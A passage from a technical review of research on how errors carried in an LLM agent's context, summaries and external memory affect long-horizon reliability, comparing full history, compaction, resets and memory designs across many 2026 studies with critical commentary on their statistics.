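The two results can both be right because the contexts contain different kinds of error. In the running-sum task, each past error concerns an earlier turn and appears in the context only as a number. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and it includes reasoning the model can copy. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without one.

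An agent meets both situations. When the web-shop agent finishes `invoice.py` and turns to the checkout page, its old mistakes concern a different problem. But by its third attempt to fix the same failing test, its context contains two wrong fixes for that test. A thinking agent may therefore gain most from a reset when it is stuck on one problem.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three percentage points on average. However, each set contained just 10 to 21 problems, and the wrong drafts came from weaker open models. A strong model may reject another model's poor draft more easily than its own plausible mistake.

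Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, report bigger losses in strong models. They asked a question again after the context showed the assistant answering it wrongly, or after the user had suggested a wrong answer. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In three small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated wrong answers rose from one to five. Nobody in this set-up objects to the wrong answer, so a model could take it as accepted, whereas an agent whose test fails has evidence against its answer. Gemini's thinking was also limited to 2,048 tokens.

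Still, when Cheng and colleagues told the models that a draft was wrong and warned against copying it, accuracy on most benchmarks stayed well below the level without a draft. An agent's transcript often contains a similar sequence, a failed attempt followed by a remark that it failed. Leaving the attempt in the context can therefore do harm even after the agent has recognized the error.

### Letting the model clean its own context

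Compaction depends on a model's ability to read a flawed history and write a better version of it. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this in two ways. In the first, the model revised the incorrect draft before using it. In the second, it wrote a high-level strategy without seeing the draft, then used that strategy to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 58% without a draft and between 23% and 34% with a wrong one, depending on the prompt. It scored only 27% after revising the draft, but 58% again after filtering it with the help of the fresh strategy. On a test of reasoning about code, it scored 76% without a draft and about 54% with a wrong one. Revision raised accuracy to 65% and filtering raised it to 63%, so filtering closed only about 40% of the gap.

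Cheng and colleagues think that revision often fails because the draft influences the model revising it. The same concern applies to a summary that an agent writes after reading its whole history. The fresh strategy avoids some of this influence and gives the model a second copy to compare with the first, as in fault-tolerant systems. A developer could try the same thing at a reset by having one instance of the model plan from the user's original request before it reads the handoff note.

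The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a draft and start again whenever it judged the draft to be wrong. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised the model's accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%. Its accuracy without a draft had been 52% before training. But the trained model became worse at using correct drafts. Agents that reset too readily could similarly lose useful work, since most of what they discard may be right.

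### Conversations without the model's earlier replies

Deleting a model's replies from a conversation tests what happens when the history mixes useful and harmful text. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models. A simulated user revealed each task in pieces over several turns. Once the conversation was finished, the researchers kept all the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

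Replacing the original replies with a short placeholder raised the average score slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second test checked whether the shorter context caused this gain by repeating the placeholder in 264 of the conversations until it was as long as the original replies. Scores in those conversations rose by 0.068 with the long placeholders and 0.069 with the short ones, so the gain came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the context.

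But the edit helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to call functions with the right arguments, and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. Scores also fell by 0.149 for one model, DeepSeek V3.2. On tasks graded as right or wrong, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded after the edit, while 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because the researchers compared each edited run with the original result, not with a second run of the unedited conversation. When they ran 60 of their strongest edits to single replies three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

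To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full task in one message. About 32% of the replacements improved the score, 11% lowered it and 58% made no difference. The choice of conversations favours improvements, since a bad result is more likely to get better than worse on a rerun. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no correlation with how far it was from the end. This matters to developers because a sliding window removes the oldest text, and in these conversations the oldest replies weren't especially harmful.

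*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real chatbot conversations and had another model judge the answers. For GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. Deleting the entire history, including the user's messages, made answers much worse.

They also estimated that 14% of GPT-5.2's answers contained something wrongly carried over from an earlier reply, such as a setting from old code. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran the 96 flagged answers in the three main categories, the judge found no carried-over errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge can hardly find an error carried over from a reply that is no longer there, and the researchers reran only the answers that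 had already gone wrong. Their test on arithmetic word problems is more convincing because it scores answers against known solutions. In that test, removing the model's replies recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when the user reveals a problem piece by piece.

In most of these conversations, the user's messages contained everything the model needed. An agent depends much more on its own history because it gets most of its information through its own actions.

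### A test in which a shorter history made things worse

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about shortening the history. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on synthetic tasks that a program can score exactly. In one task the model keeps several account balances up to date, in another it tracks the value of a variable among distracting statements, and in a third it applies a series of edits to a short text. In a fourth, it makes tool calls to follow a hidden chain of links.

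For the first three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations. The model received them one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single message. The shortened history consisted of some carried state and a window of recent turns.

Mittal measures the decline by how much the log-odds of completing the whole task change each time the number of operations doubles. This slope was -0.44 with the full history and -0.69 with the shortened one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.000003). At these slopes, a model that completes 80% of two-operation tasks under both conditions would complete about 41% of 32-operation tasks with the full history and 20% with the shortened one. When all the operations arrived in one message, the slope was -0.40, not significantly different from the slope with the full history. Mittal concludes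 that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context, and warns developers against simply truncating the context.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The figures don't establish that, because accuracy can also fall under a constant hazard if errors persist, and according to the paper, models rarely recover after an error. A wrong account balance makes later balances wrong too, unless the scoring allows for the inherited error, as it does in the running-sum test. With a constant 2% risk of a first error at each step and no recovery, the share of correct steps would fall from 98% at the first step to 52% at step 32.

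The paper has other weaknesses. The nine models include Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and even the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, are well behind those of 2026. None of them reasons at length by default. The tasks had at most 32 short operations, so even the full history was probably too short to cause much long-context degradation for the study to detect. The most dramatic result is that all nine models failed most of the 16-step tool tasks, but it isn't evidence about shortened histories, because Mittal compared the three presentations only on the other tasks. All success rates for the tool task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each combination of model and length was run only 15 times.

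Mittal is the sole author, and some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text describes eight of the nine models as near perfect on the shortest tool task, but the results list only seven. The paper also projects success at longer task lengths using the formula r^n, with an average per-step reliability of r = 0.61. It gives 42% for eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. No single value of r produces the published projections, which would require about 0.90 at eight steps, 0.96 at 30 steps and 0.986 at 100 steps.

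Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce values like these. The hard tasks would fail almost at once, and the easy ones would keep the average up at long lengths. But the paper doesn't describe such a calculation, so the projections aren't a sound basis for planning.

The comparison between full and shortened histories doesn't depend on these projections and deserves to be taken seriously, but the paper has only one sentence on how the shortened history was made. It doesn't specify whether the program or the model wrote the carried state, or report the effect for each task separately. In all three tasks, an agent can continue from a complete and correct record of the current state. An agent with the right balances, for example, doesn't need to know how they came about. The most likely explanation for models failing faster with the shortened history is therefore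 that the record was sometimes incomplete or wrong. Mittal's interpretation is instead that the models lost the support of their earlier reasoning.

### When removing history helps

The sliding-window result and Mittal's result are compatible if removing history takes away text that causes errors but may also take away facts that the next step needs. In the running-sum task, any window that includes the last answer contains the whole state. With several accounts, such a window can miss part of the state. If there are five accounts and each operation changes one at random, there is a 33% chance that none of the last five operations touched a given account. A model given only those operations can't determine that account's balance unless the carried state includes it.

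Suppose a model makes an error on 3% of steps with its full history and on 1% with a short, correct context. Suppose also that the short context omits or misstates a necessary fact in a fraction m of steps, and that the model always fails on those steps. Its error rate with the short context is then m + 0.01(1 − m), so shortening the history lowers the error rate only if m is below about 2%.

The two experiments also measure different things. Sinha and colleagues don't penalize a turn for starting from a wrong total left by the previous turn, so their single-turn score doesn't reflect damage to the carried state, whereas Mittal's success rate for whole tasks does. A technique could improve the first measure and worsen the second in the same runs.

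*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) comes close to showing this. An 8-billion-parameter model worked through branching tasks with either the ordinary history or a compact view of the current state. In the longer version of the task, the compact view raised the share of correct next actions in the later stages from 38.8% to 77.5%. But completed tasks rose only from 1 to 3 out of 20, which could easily be chance, and average progress fell from 39.7% to 34.1%, which is also within the range of chance. Part of the gain in correct next actions may be an artefact, because the compact view and the scoring both followed one standard order of actions, although other orders were also valid.

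The same reasoning could explain why removing replies helped with function calls and hurt with programming in the study by Li and colleagues. The model can write a function call from the user's messages alone, but in a programming task its earlier replies may contain a draft that it would otherwise have to write again. The study didn't test this explanation.

None of the 2026 studies repeats the running-sum test on a current frontier model, but their results suggest that the history still causes some errors in strong models. GPT-5 scored a few points lower when it was shown wrong drafts, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 did better on average without their earlier replies. As models become less sensitive to their history, a reset has to lose less information to be worthwhile. If a model's error rate is 1.2% with its full history, instead of 3%, and still 1% in a short, correct context, then shortening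 the context reduces errors only if the carried-over state causes a failure at fewer than about one step in 500.

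## Experiments with wrong values in carried notes and external memory

The harm a wrong value does in the carried state depends on how long it stays there. The repair model represents this as a chance of repair at each reset. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) divides the effect of a bad memory into three stages: whether it changes the agent's next action, whether it keeps affecting later actions, and whether the agent recovers. Researchers can measure the last two stages by planting a wrong value and observing what the model does with it.

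### A counter that is off by ten

Thomas Serval ran such a test for *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using a bookkeeping task of 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, receives a record containing a four-character code, two integers and a random string. The model replies with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead. Its replies stay in the context whether or not they are correct.

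In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the counter wrong, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. The hazard for errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, but the hazard for errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

Part of this rise comes from harder steps late in the task, since a code can recur after 150 or 300 records only once that many records have gone by. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so it didn't get worse at catching these duplicates. But it also wrongly called 39 new codes duplicates after step 200, compared with only one before, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

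Serval then had the program replace the number in the model's latest reply with the true value plus 10 shortly after step 100, leaving everything else unchanged. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number for at least 16 steps, so the chance of it correcting the count unprompted was probably below 1% per step.

The context still contained evidence of the error. If the model's earlier replies ran up to 100 and the altered one read 111, comparing the two lines would have exposed the jump. But the task was to carry the previous value forward, so continuing from 111 was a reasonable way to follow the instructions. The experiment shows that the model didn't correct the jump unprompted, but it doesn't establish whether the model could detect one.

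In a second set of runs, the program made the same change but added a line with the last valid counter before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. An oracle program calculated the number in the reminder from the count of messages sent, so the result shows that an independent correct copy helps. It doesn't show that a model's own summaries would help, because a model summarizing this history would most likely have copied the wrong number.

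### Inserted text and the counter

Serval also disrupted the counter without changing its value. It inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record and removed the block from the history afterwards. The counter then failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and about two thirds of all replies contained a wrong count. The block had no clear effect on the codes and sums. It made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, so length is unlikely to be the main cause.

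Useful text was no safer. A list of the codes seen so far cut errors in duplicate recognition by about three quarters on one machine, but it also broke the counter in every run, typically by step 18 instead of step 114. A list in the same format with codes that never occurred in the task did about as much damage, and Serval withdrew an earlier claim that the damage depended on the block's content. Many memory systems insert retrieved notes just before the current message, where these blocks were placed. Such notes could help with one part of a step and disrupt another, and a developer who measures only the first part wouldn't notice.

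The oracle's reminder kept the counter from failing here too. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in none when the reminder followed the block, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder.

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that had an error, five never returned to the right count and one returned to it only briefly. Four recovered and later relapsed, four stayed correct until step 200, and one had its error too late to judge. A context reset also supplies its information once, at the start, but it removes the old replies with the wrong count, which conflicted with the reminder in this test. A correct handoff note should therefore keep the count right more reliably than a single reminder did, though Serval didn't test a reset with such a note.

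All of these results come from one small model, and its only carried state was a number that goes up by one.

### Copying exact numbers through 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b a more demanding state to carry by having it compute MD5. This standard algorithm turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds. Exact tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy the right numbers from each result into later calls. A wrong 32-bit number looks just like a right one, so a mistake is not visible the way a jump in a counter is.

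On one provider's servers, 34 of 105 logged runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these were correct. If every call had the same chance of error, this 62% success rate would correspond to an error in about 0.25% of calls. That estimate is too low if some of the other 71 runs failed because the model lost track. Many of them stopped early or looped, but the 71 also include runs that the researchers aborted during development. On another provider's servers, the same model finished only two runs, both with wrong results.

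The most common new error was in the reordering at the end of each round, when the old numbers move to new positions and the latest result takes the free one. The model also dropped calls, repeated them or stopped too soon. In seven long runs it skipped rounds 40 to 47, which never happened in a successful run. Because this mistake recurs at the same place, several instances of the model could all make it, and a majority vote might not remove it. Once a number was wrong, the calculation stayed wrong to the end.

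Writing the state down did not prevent these errors. The four numbers were always in the context, because they appeared in the tool calls and results. But success collapsed when the program did not also keep the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Runs failed even when the program kept that reasoning word for word but moved it from the model's separate reasoning channel into its ordinary replies, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls.

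Pai and Xian don't say how many runs this comparison used, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, a handoff note with all the right facts may still be a poor substitute for the history, because the model also depends on where the facts appear and in what form. The result also counts against the suggestion by Sinha and colleagues that thinking models benefit from losing their old reasoning, at least for this model and task. Pai and Xian propose giving the model a tool to save the four numbers outside the context and reload them, but they haven't tested it.

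### When the source is gone

Compaction can remove the evidence against a wrong value, which the model in Serval's test had but didn't use. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests this case with a running ledger, in which the model repeatedly reads its memory, acts, and compresses the result into the next memory. The experimenters planted one wrong subtotal in the first round. In eight-round chains, an average of 7.3 rounds came out wrong with a Llama model and 7.0 with Claude Sonnet. Correcting the subtotal at the end of the chain helped little, and hardly at all in longer chains.

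Without the planted error, no round went wrong. In the repair model's terms, compression in this simple task almost never corrupted a good state or repaired a bad one. The paper attributes the error's spread to the loss of the original entries, which the model needs to recompute the total. Storing the entries ahead of the subtotal only delayed the problem until the memory ran out of room for them.

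*MemDoctor* (2026) provides direct evidence that redundant copies limit the damage from a wrong note. The study planted errors in the memories of agents that work with both text and images. When the agent had no other evidence, a distorted value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points compared with a harmless edit. When other records or stored images still supported the right answer, the increase was 10 points.

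The copies did not necessarily remove the wrong note, though. Overall, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. When asked to look for faults, the model found none in two thirds of these cases. After feedback on its answer, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the stored record seemed to support the answer. An agent that is told of a failure may therefore correct the wrong thing and keep the faulty note.

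### Agents that reuse their own past work

Some agents keep a memory across tasks and can use past results as examples for new tasks. Errors then build up from task to task instead of from step to step, but the mechanism is similar. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This effect, which they call experience-following, helps when the stored output is right but spreads the error when it is wrong.

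The experiments tested three agents: one writes code to query medical records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records in its memory and followed one of four rules for adding its own results. The table shows the share of tasks it then completed correctly.

| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
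|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When the medical agent saved everything, about 87% of what it saved was wrong. Saving only the results that a language model approved more than doubled the agent's accuracy over saving everything, but the driving agent did worse with approved results than with no additions. Only checking results against known answers helped all three agents. Deployed agents rarely have known answers, although in programming, tests that people wrote beforehand can serve a similar purpose.

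To test whether the stored errors caused the losses, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced its own stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved every result or only those a model approved, as expected if errors in memory produce further errors. The gap closed when the agent used the strict check.

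An unreliable check can also do harm when it is used to decide which records to delete. The researchers tried removing records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When they used a language model as the judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because the judge itself made too many errors.

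*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) questions whether agents should store their conclusions at all. An agent might infer a wrong rule from its past runs and follow it in later ones. Even if someone deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the records of runs that the rule influenced. The paper calls this error reproduction. Its alternative is to keep only the raw records of earlier runs and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few relevant records, sometimes writes guidance from them, and discards the guidance after the task.

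Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the new design averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for a memory of raw records and 49.0% for a memory of rules. It also needed the fewest model calls on average, so returning to the original records doesn't have to require more calls if the agent retrieves only a few of them.

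These results favour going back to the record, but they don't prove that error reproduction explains the difference. Rules derived from apparently harmful rules were more often harmful themselves, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish a cause. In a direct test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded at 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules, so having wrong rules rather than none made a difference of only one task.

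Checking rules before storing them only partly helped. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, the design with a memory of rules improved its success rate on a simulated shopping site from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the design that otherwise discards its guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### A memory of fixed length, rewritten hundreds of times

The most encouraging results for repeated summaries come from *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens and overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each chunk. At the end, it answers a question from that memory alone. Nothing checks what the model writes to memory, and although the document still exists, the model never rereads it.

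The larger of two trained models, with 14 billion parameters, answered 80.5% of questions correctly on 7,000-token documents and 71.1% on 3.5-million-token documents, which take about 700 rewrites. If the whole drop came from rewrites losing a necessary fact, the loss would be about 0.02% per rewrite, or perhaps twice that, because facts in the middle of a document go through only half of the rewrites. This estimate is rough because the scores appear to be based on 128 questions per length, which makes the drop about 12 questions. Still, a similar model that read the whole document at once fell from 60% to zero by 896,000 tokens.

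This low loss depended on training. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded every rewrite in a run if the final answer was correct. Without this training, accuracy still declined substantially as documents grew longer. An agent that is only told to summarize its history may therefore lose much more per rewrite.

The task was also easier than an agent's work in two ways. The model knew the question while it read, so it could judge what to keep, whereas an agent often can't tell which details it will need forty steps later. The facts also came from a document the model hadn't written, so the test doesn't measure what happens to the model's own errors. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how an incorrect claim can carry over from one version of a memory to the next, and recommends measuring this together with the survival of correct facts, because a memory could otherwise score well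 by dropping everything.

*AMBER* (2026) reports on memories of this kind in web agents. When the environment rejected an invalid action, the error message was still in the overwritten memory two steps later in only 26% of runs, and five steps later in fewer than 1%. Agents with MemAgent's memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents whose memory could only grow. Overwriting can remove the feedback that would have let the agent correct its mistake.

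### Rereading the source

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a programming environment instead of replacing it with a summary. The model writes code to search the input, split it up and call itself on selected passages. As in MemAgent, the model writes its own intermediate results, but the full text remains available, so it can compare any result with the passage it came from, though it may not do so.

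With GPT-5, this method beat compaction by a median of 26% across the benchmarks tested, at a similar cost. The benchmarks scored whole tasks, so this gain doesn't establish how often single steps went wrong. The method can also go wrong in new ways. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that nesting the calls more deeply led to redundant calls and answers in broken formats.

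In these tasks, the source was supplied as input. A developer could apply the same idea to an agent by saving its full history to disk before compaction. But that history would include the agent's mistakes, so a search could return a wrong statement without the evidence against it.

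## Benchmark comparisons of full history, compaction and resets

Developers usually choose between these techniques by comparing scores on whole tasks, such as whether the agent fixes a bug. These scores reflect both new errors and those the agent inherits from its notes, and they improve when the agent repairs its mistakes. But they measure the error rate per step only indirectly, and most benchmark runs are short.

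### Compaction in runs of ordinary length

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple agent on six benchmarks, both with its full history and with compaction. In the compaction runs, the model wrote a description of its current state whenever the context reached a set threshold. The program then started a new context with the original task and that description, so each compaction was also a context reset.

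Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, consist of real software bugs. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-bench and BFCLv3 test tool use. The researchers lowered the context limit in steps, from 48,000 tokens to 16,000 on the first four benchmarks and to as little as 8,000 on τ²-bench.

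Across 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, compaction changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by -3.7 to +5.6 percentage points relative to full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by -3.3 to +4.4. Opus scored higher in 11 combinations and lower in 10, while GPT 5.6 Sol scored higher in 8 and lower in 12. The results were fairly evenly split except on FRAMES, where both models lost between 1.3 and 3.7 points at every limit. On FRAMES the agent's findings exist only in its context, whereas a coding agent's edits stay in the files.

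The study provides little evidence about very long contexts. With a full history, the median run on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench peaked at only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. Even at the tightest limits, the median run compacted at most twice on the five benchmarks with compaction counts.

In their direct comparison of the techniques, Belcak and colleagues use the compaction limit that scored best for each model, which exaggerates the gain from compaction because they chose it after seeing the results. If four limits are equally good and their measured scores scatter by 2 points, the best of the four will on average look 2 points better than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, the best limits gained 4.8 points for Opus and 4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. Averaged over all four limits, the gains were 2.3 and about 1.5 points.

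Compaction may not have caused the larger figure for GPT 5.6 Sol. That figure came from the 48,000-token limit, where the model compacted 0.4 times per run on average, so more than half of the runs never compacted. The median run was also 22,000 tokens long, compared with 18,000 with the full history. Something other than compaction probably differed between the two sets of runs, such as the agent's instructions.

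Smaller open models did less well. At the 16,000-token limit, all five tested lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 3.6 points, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its verbose runs left too little room for progress between compactions. At 32,000 tokens, three of the five were within a point of their full-history scores.

### A new context after every action

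In the most extreme version of the test, the agent received a new context for every action, containing the task and a written description of the work's current state. The model took one action, read the result and updated the description, and the program discarded the rest of the context. An earlier mistake could therefore affect the next step only through the description or the files.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best compaction setting | New context after every action | Median peak context, full history | Median peak context, one action |
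|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the differences there mean that Opus solved about four more tasks and GPT 5.6 Sol about three fewer. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Opus solved one more and GPT 5.6 Sol ten fewer.

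This limits how much damage a reset can do to a coding agent. If a run takes about 20 actions, the two-point drop of GPT 5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to a net loss of about 0.12% per rewrite. A 5% chance of ruining the task at each rewrite, as in the earlier illustration, would have ruined nearly two thirds of the runs. The shorter context may also have helped the agent, so the loss caused by the rewrites themselves may be larger than 0.12%. The estimate applies to agents that always receive the original task and can reopen every file.

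The content of the notes probably helped too. Belcak and colleagues found that the best notes were briefs for the remaining work rather than faithful summaries of what had happened. They contained a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, the criteria for completion, and any facts or file locations the rest of the plan required.

The researchers also describe a task on which any such note must fail. An agent watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to report the result of a particular one, but a note of limited length can't hold all the tosses. The researchers propose that the program keep a searchable log of every message, so that the agent can look up the toss it needs.

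### Thresholds and methods in runs of several hours

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs in which agents compacted many times. The tasks came from PaperBench (reproducing a machine-learning paper), ProgramBench (rebuilding an existing program without seeing its source code) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model). By default, the agent compacted by writing a summary that replaced the whole history, including the user's first message.

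The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. The study also included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it compacted too rarely to be informative.

The threshold had no measurable effect on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed, perhaps because nearly all of the agent's progress there is saved in its files. The PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion.

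Across all benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined after about eight compactions in a run, while GPT-5.4's showed no decline even after 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models trained for long windows may have had more practice at continuing from a summary. But frequent compaction can also be a sign that a run is going badly. In the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions, the agent spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading the same files.

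The evidence is limited for such a costly experiment. The researchers ran each of three PaperBench papers twice per setting, so each average rests on about six runs. They also excluded runs without a valid submission. Every PaperBench run produced one, but on the other two benchmarks, a summary so bad that the agent never produced a valid submission could have removed the run from the average instead of lowering it.

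The study had no arm without compaction either. Its highest compaction threshold was 38% of a million-token window, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would deteriorate with 900,000 tokens of history.

At the 160,000-token threshold, Salle and colleagues compared the default summary with four alternatives, and none of them did better:

- **Removing old tool outputs** before summarizing left PaperBench scores about the same.
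- **Saving the full history to disk** and telling the agent where to find it also left the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about the same, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.
- **Removing the model's earlier reasoning** before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43 and did not hurt the other two models.
- **Having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary** also left GPT-5.4 at 0.43 and more than halved the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, to 0.18, but didn't measurably affect Opus 4.6.

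The saved history is the most surprising failure because it gives the agent a redundant copy, which a plain summary lacks. But the agent benefits only if it consults that copy, and it has little reason to search a long file when it doesn't know what its summary left out.

Like Salle and colleagues after them, Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) found that simply deleting old content can work as well as summarizing it. On SWE-bench Verified, replacing an agent's older tool outputs with a placeholder let it solve as many tasks as model-written summaries did, at lower cost. Those runs were much shorter, and both methods kept the original task in the context.

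The summaries dropped many of the rules the agents had received. The benchmark scores barely measure this loss, so they can stay stable despite it.

### Search agents and the room to continue

Search agents depend more on their notes, because their progress consists of facts they have found and leads they have ruled out. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of a summary matters for these agents. At regular intervals, their program gives the model a checklist. The model should summarize if it has just finished a subtask or is converging on an answer, and continue if it is in the middle of something or stuck. It must quote the transcript to support its decision.

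The table compares this method with several fixed rules, which apply when the context reaches 30% of the window. It shows the average accuracy of three open models on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks.

| Treatment of the history | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, stop when the window is full | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Discard everything at 30% | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
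| Keep only the last three turns at 30% | 41.2% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Summarize at 30% | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Summarize when the checklist permits | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

Self-timed summaries scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than summaries triggered at a fixed threshold. This gain required the checklist, since GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 41.0% when it could summarize at any point without one. A reset in the middle of a subtask apparently loses more than one at a natural break, so the loss per reset in the theoretical model isn't constant. Developers can reduce it by timing resets better, even if the summaries don't improve.

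The agents in the first row of the table had to stop when the context window was full, while the compacting agents could continue searching, so the first row isn't a fair test of whether a long history raises the error rate. Discarding the whole history improved the average for all three models, even though it left the agent with none of its earlier findings. This produced about half of the gain from fixed-threshold summaries. Keeping the last three turns worked about as well as a summary.

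DeepSeek made a similar comparison for search agents in its 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, with discarding all tool history as one option. Salle and colleagues describe these strategies as a way to give the model more computation than one context window allows. ReSum (2025), another system they describe, fine-tunes a separate model to write the summaries and uses reinforcement learning to train the agent to continue from them. Its scores therefore reflect training as well as compaction.

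VG and PS (2026) provide more direct evidence that room in the context window can matter. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, they tested their company's own product by running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice with compaction and twice without, in a window of about 49,000 tokens. They then separated the pairs of runs in which at least one run's context had passed the compaction threshold from the pairs in which neither had.

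In the 102 long pairs, the agent solved 42 tasks without compaction and 54 with it (p = 0.043). In the 98 short pairs, where compaction never ran, it solved 44 and 45, respectively. Separating the pairs by length keeps the short runs from hiding an effect that can occur only in long ones.

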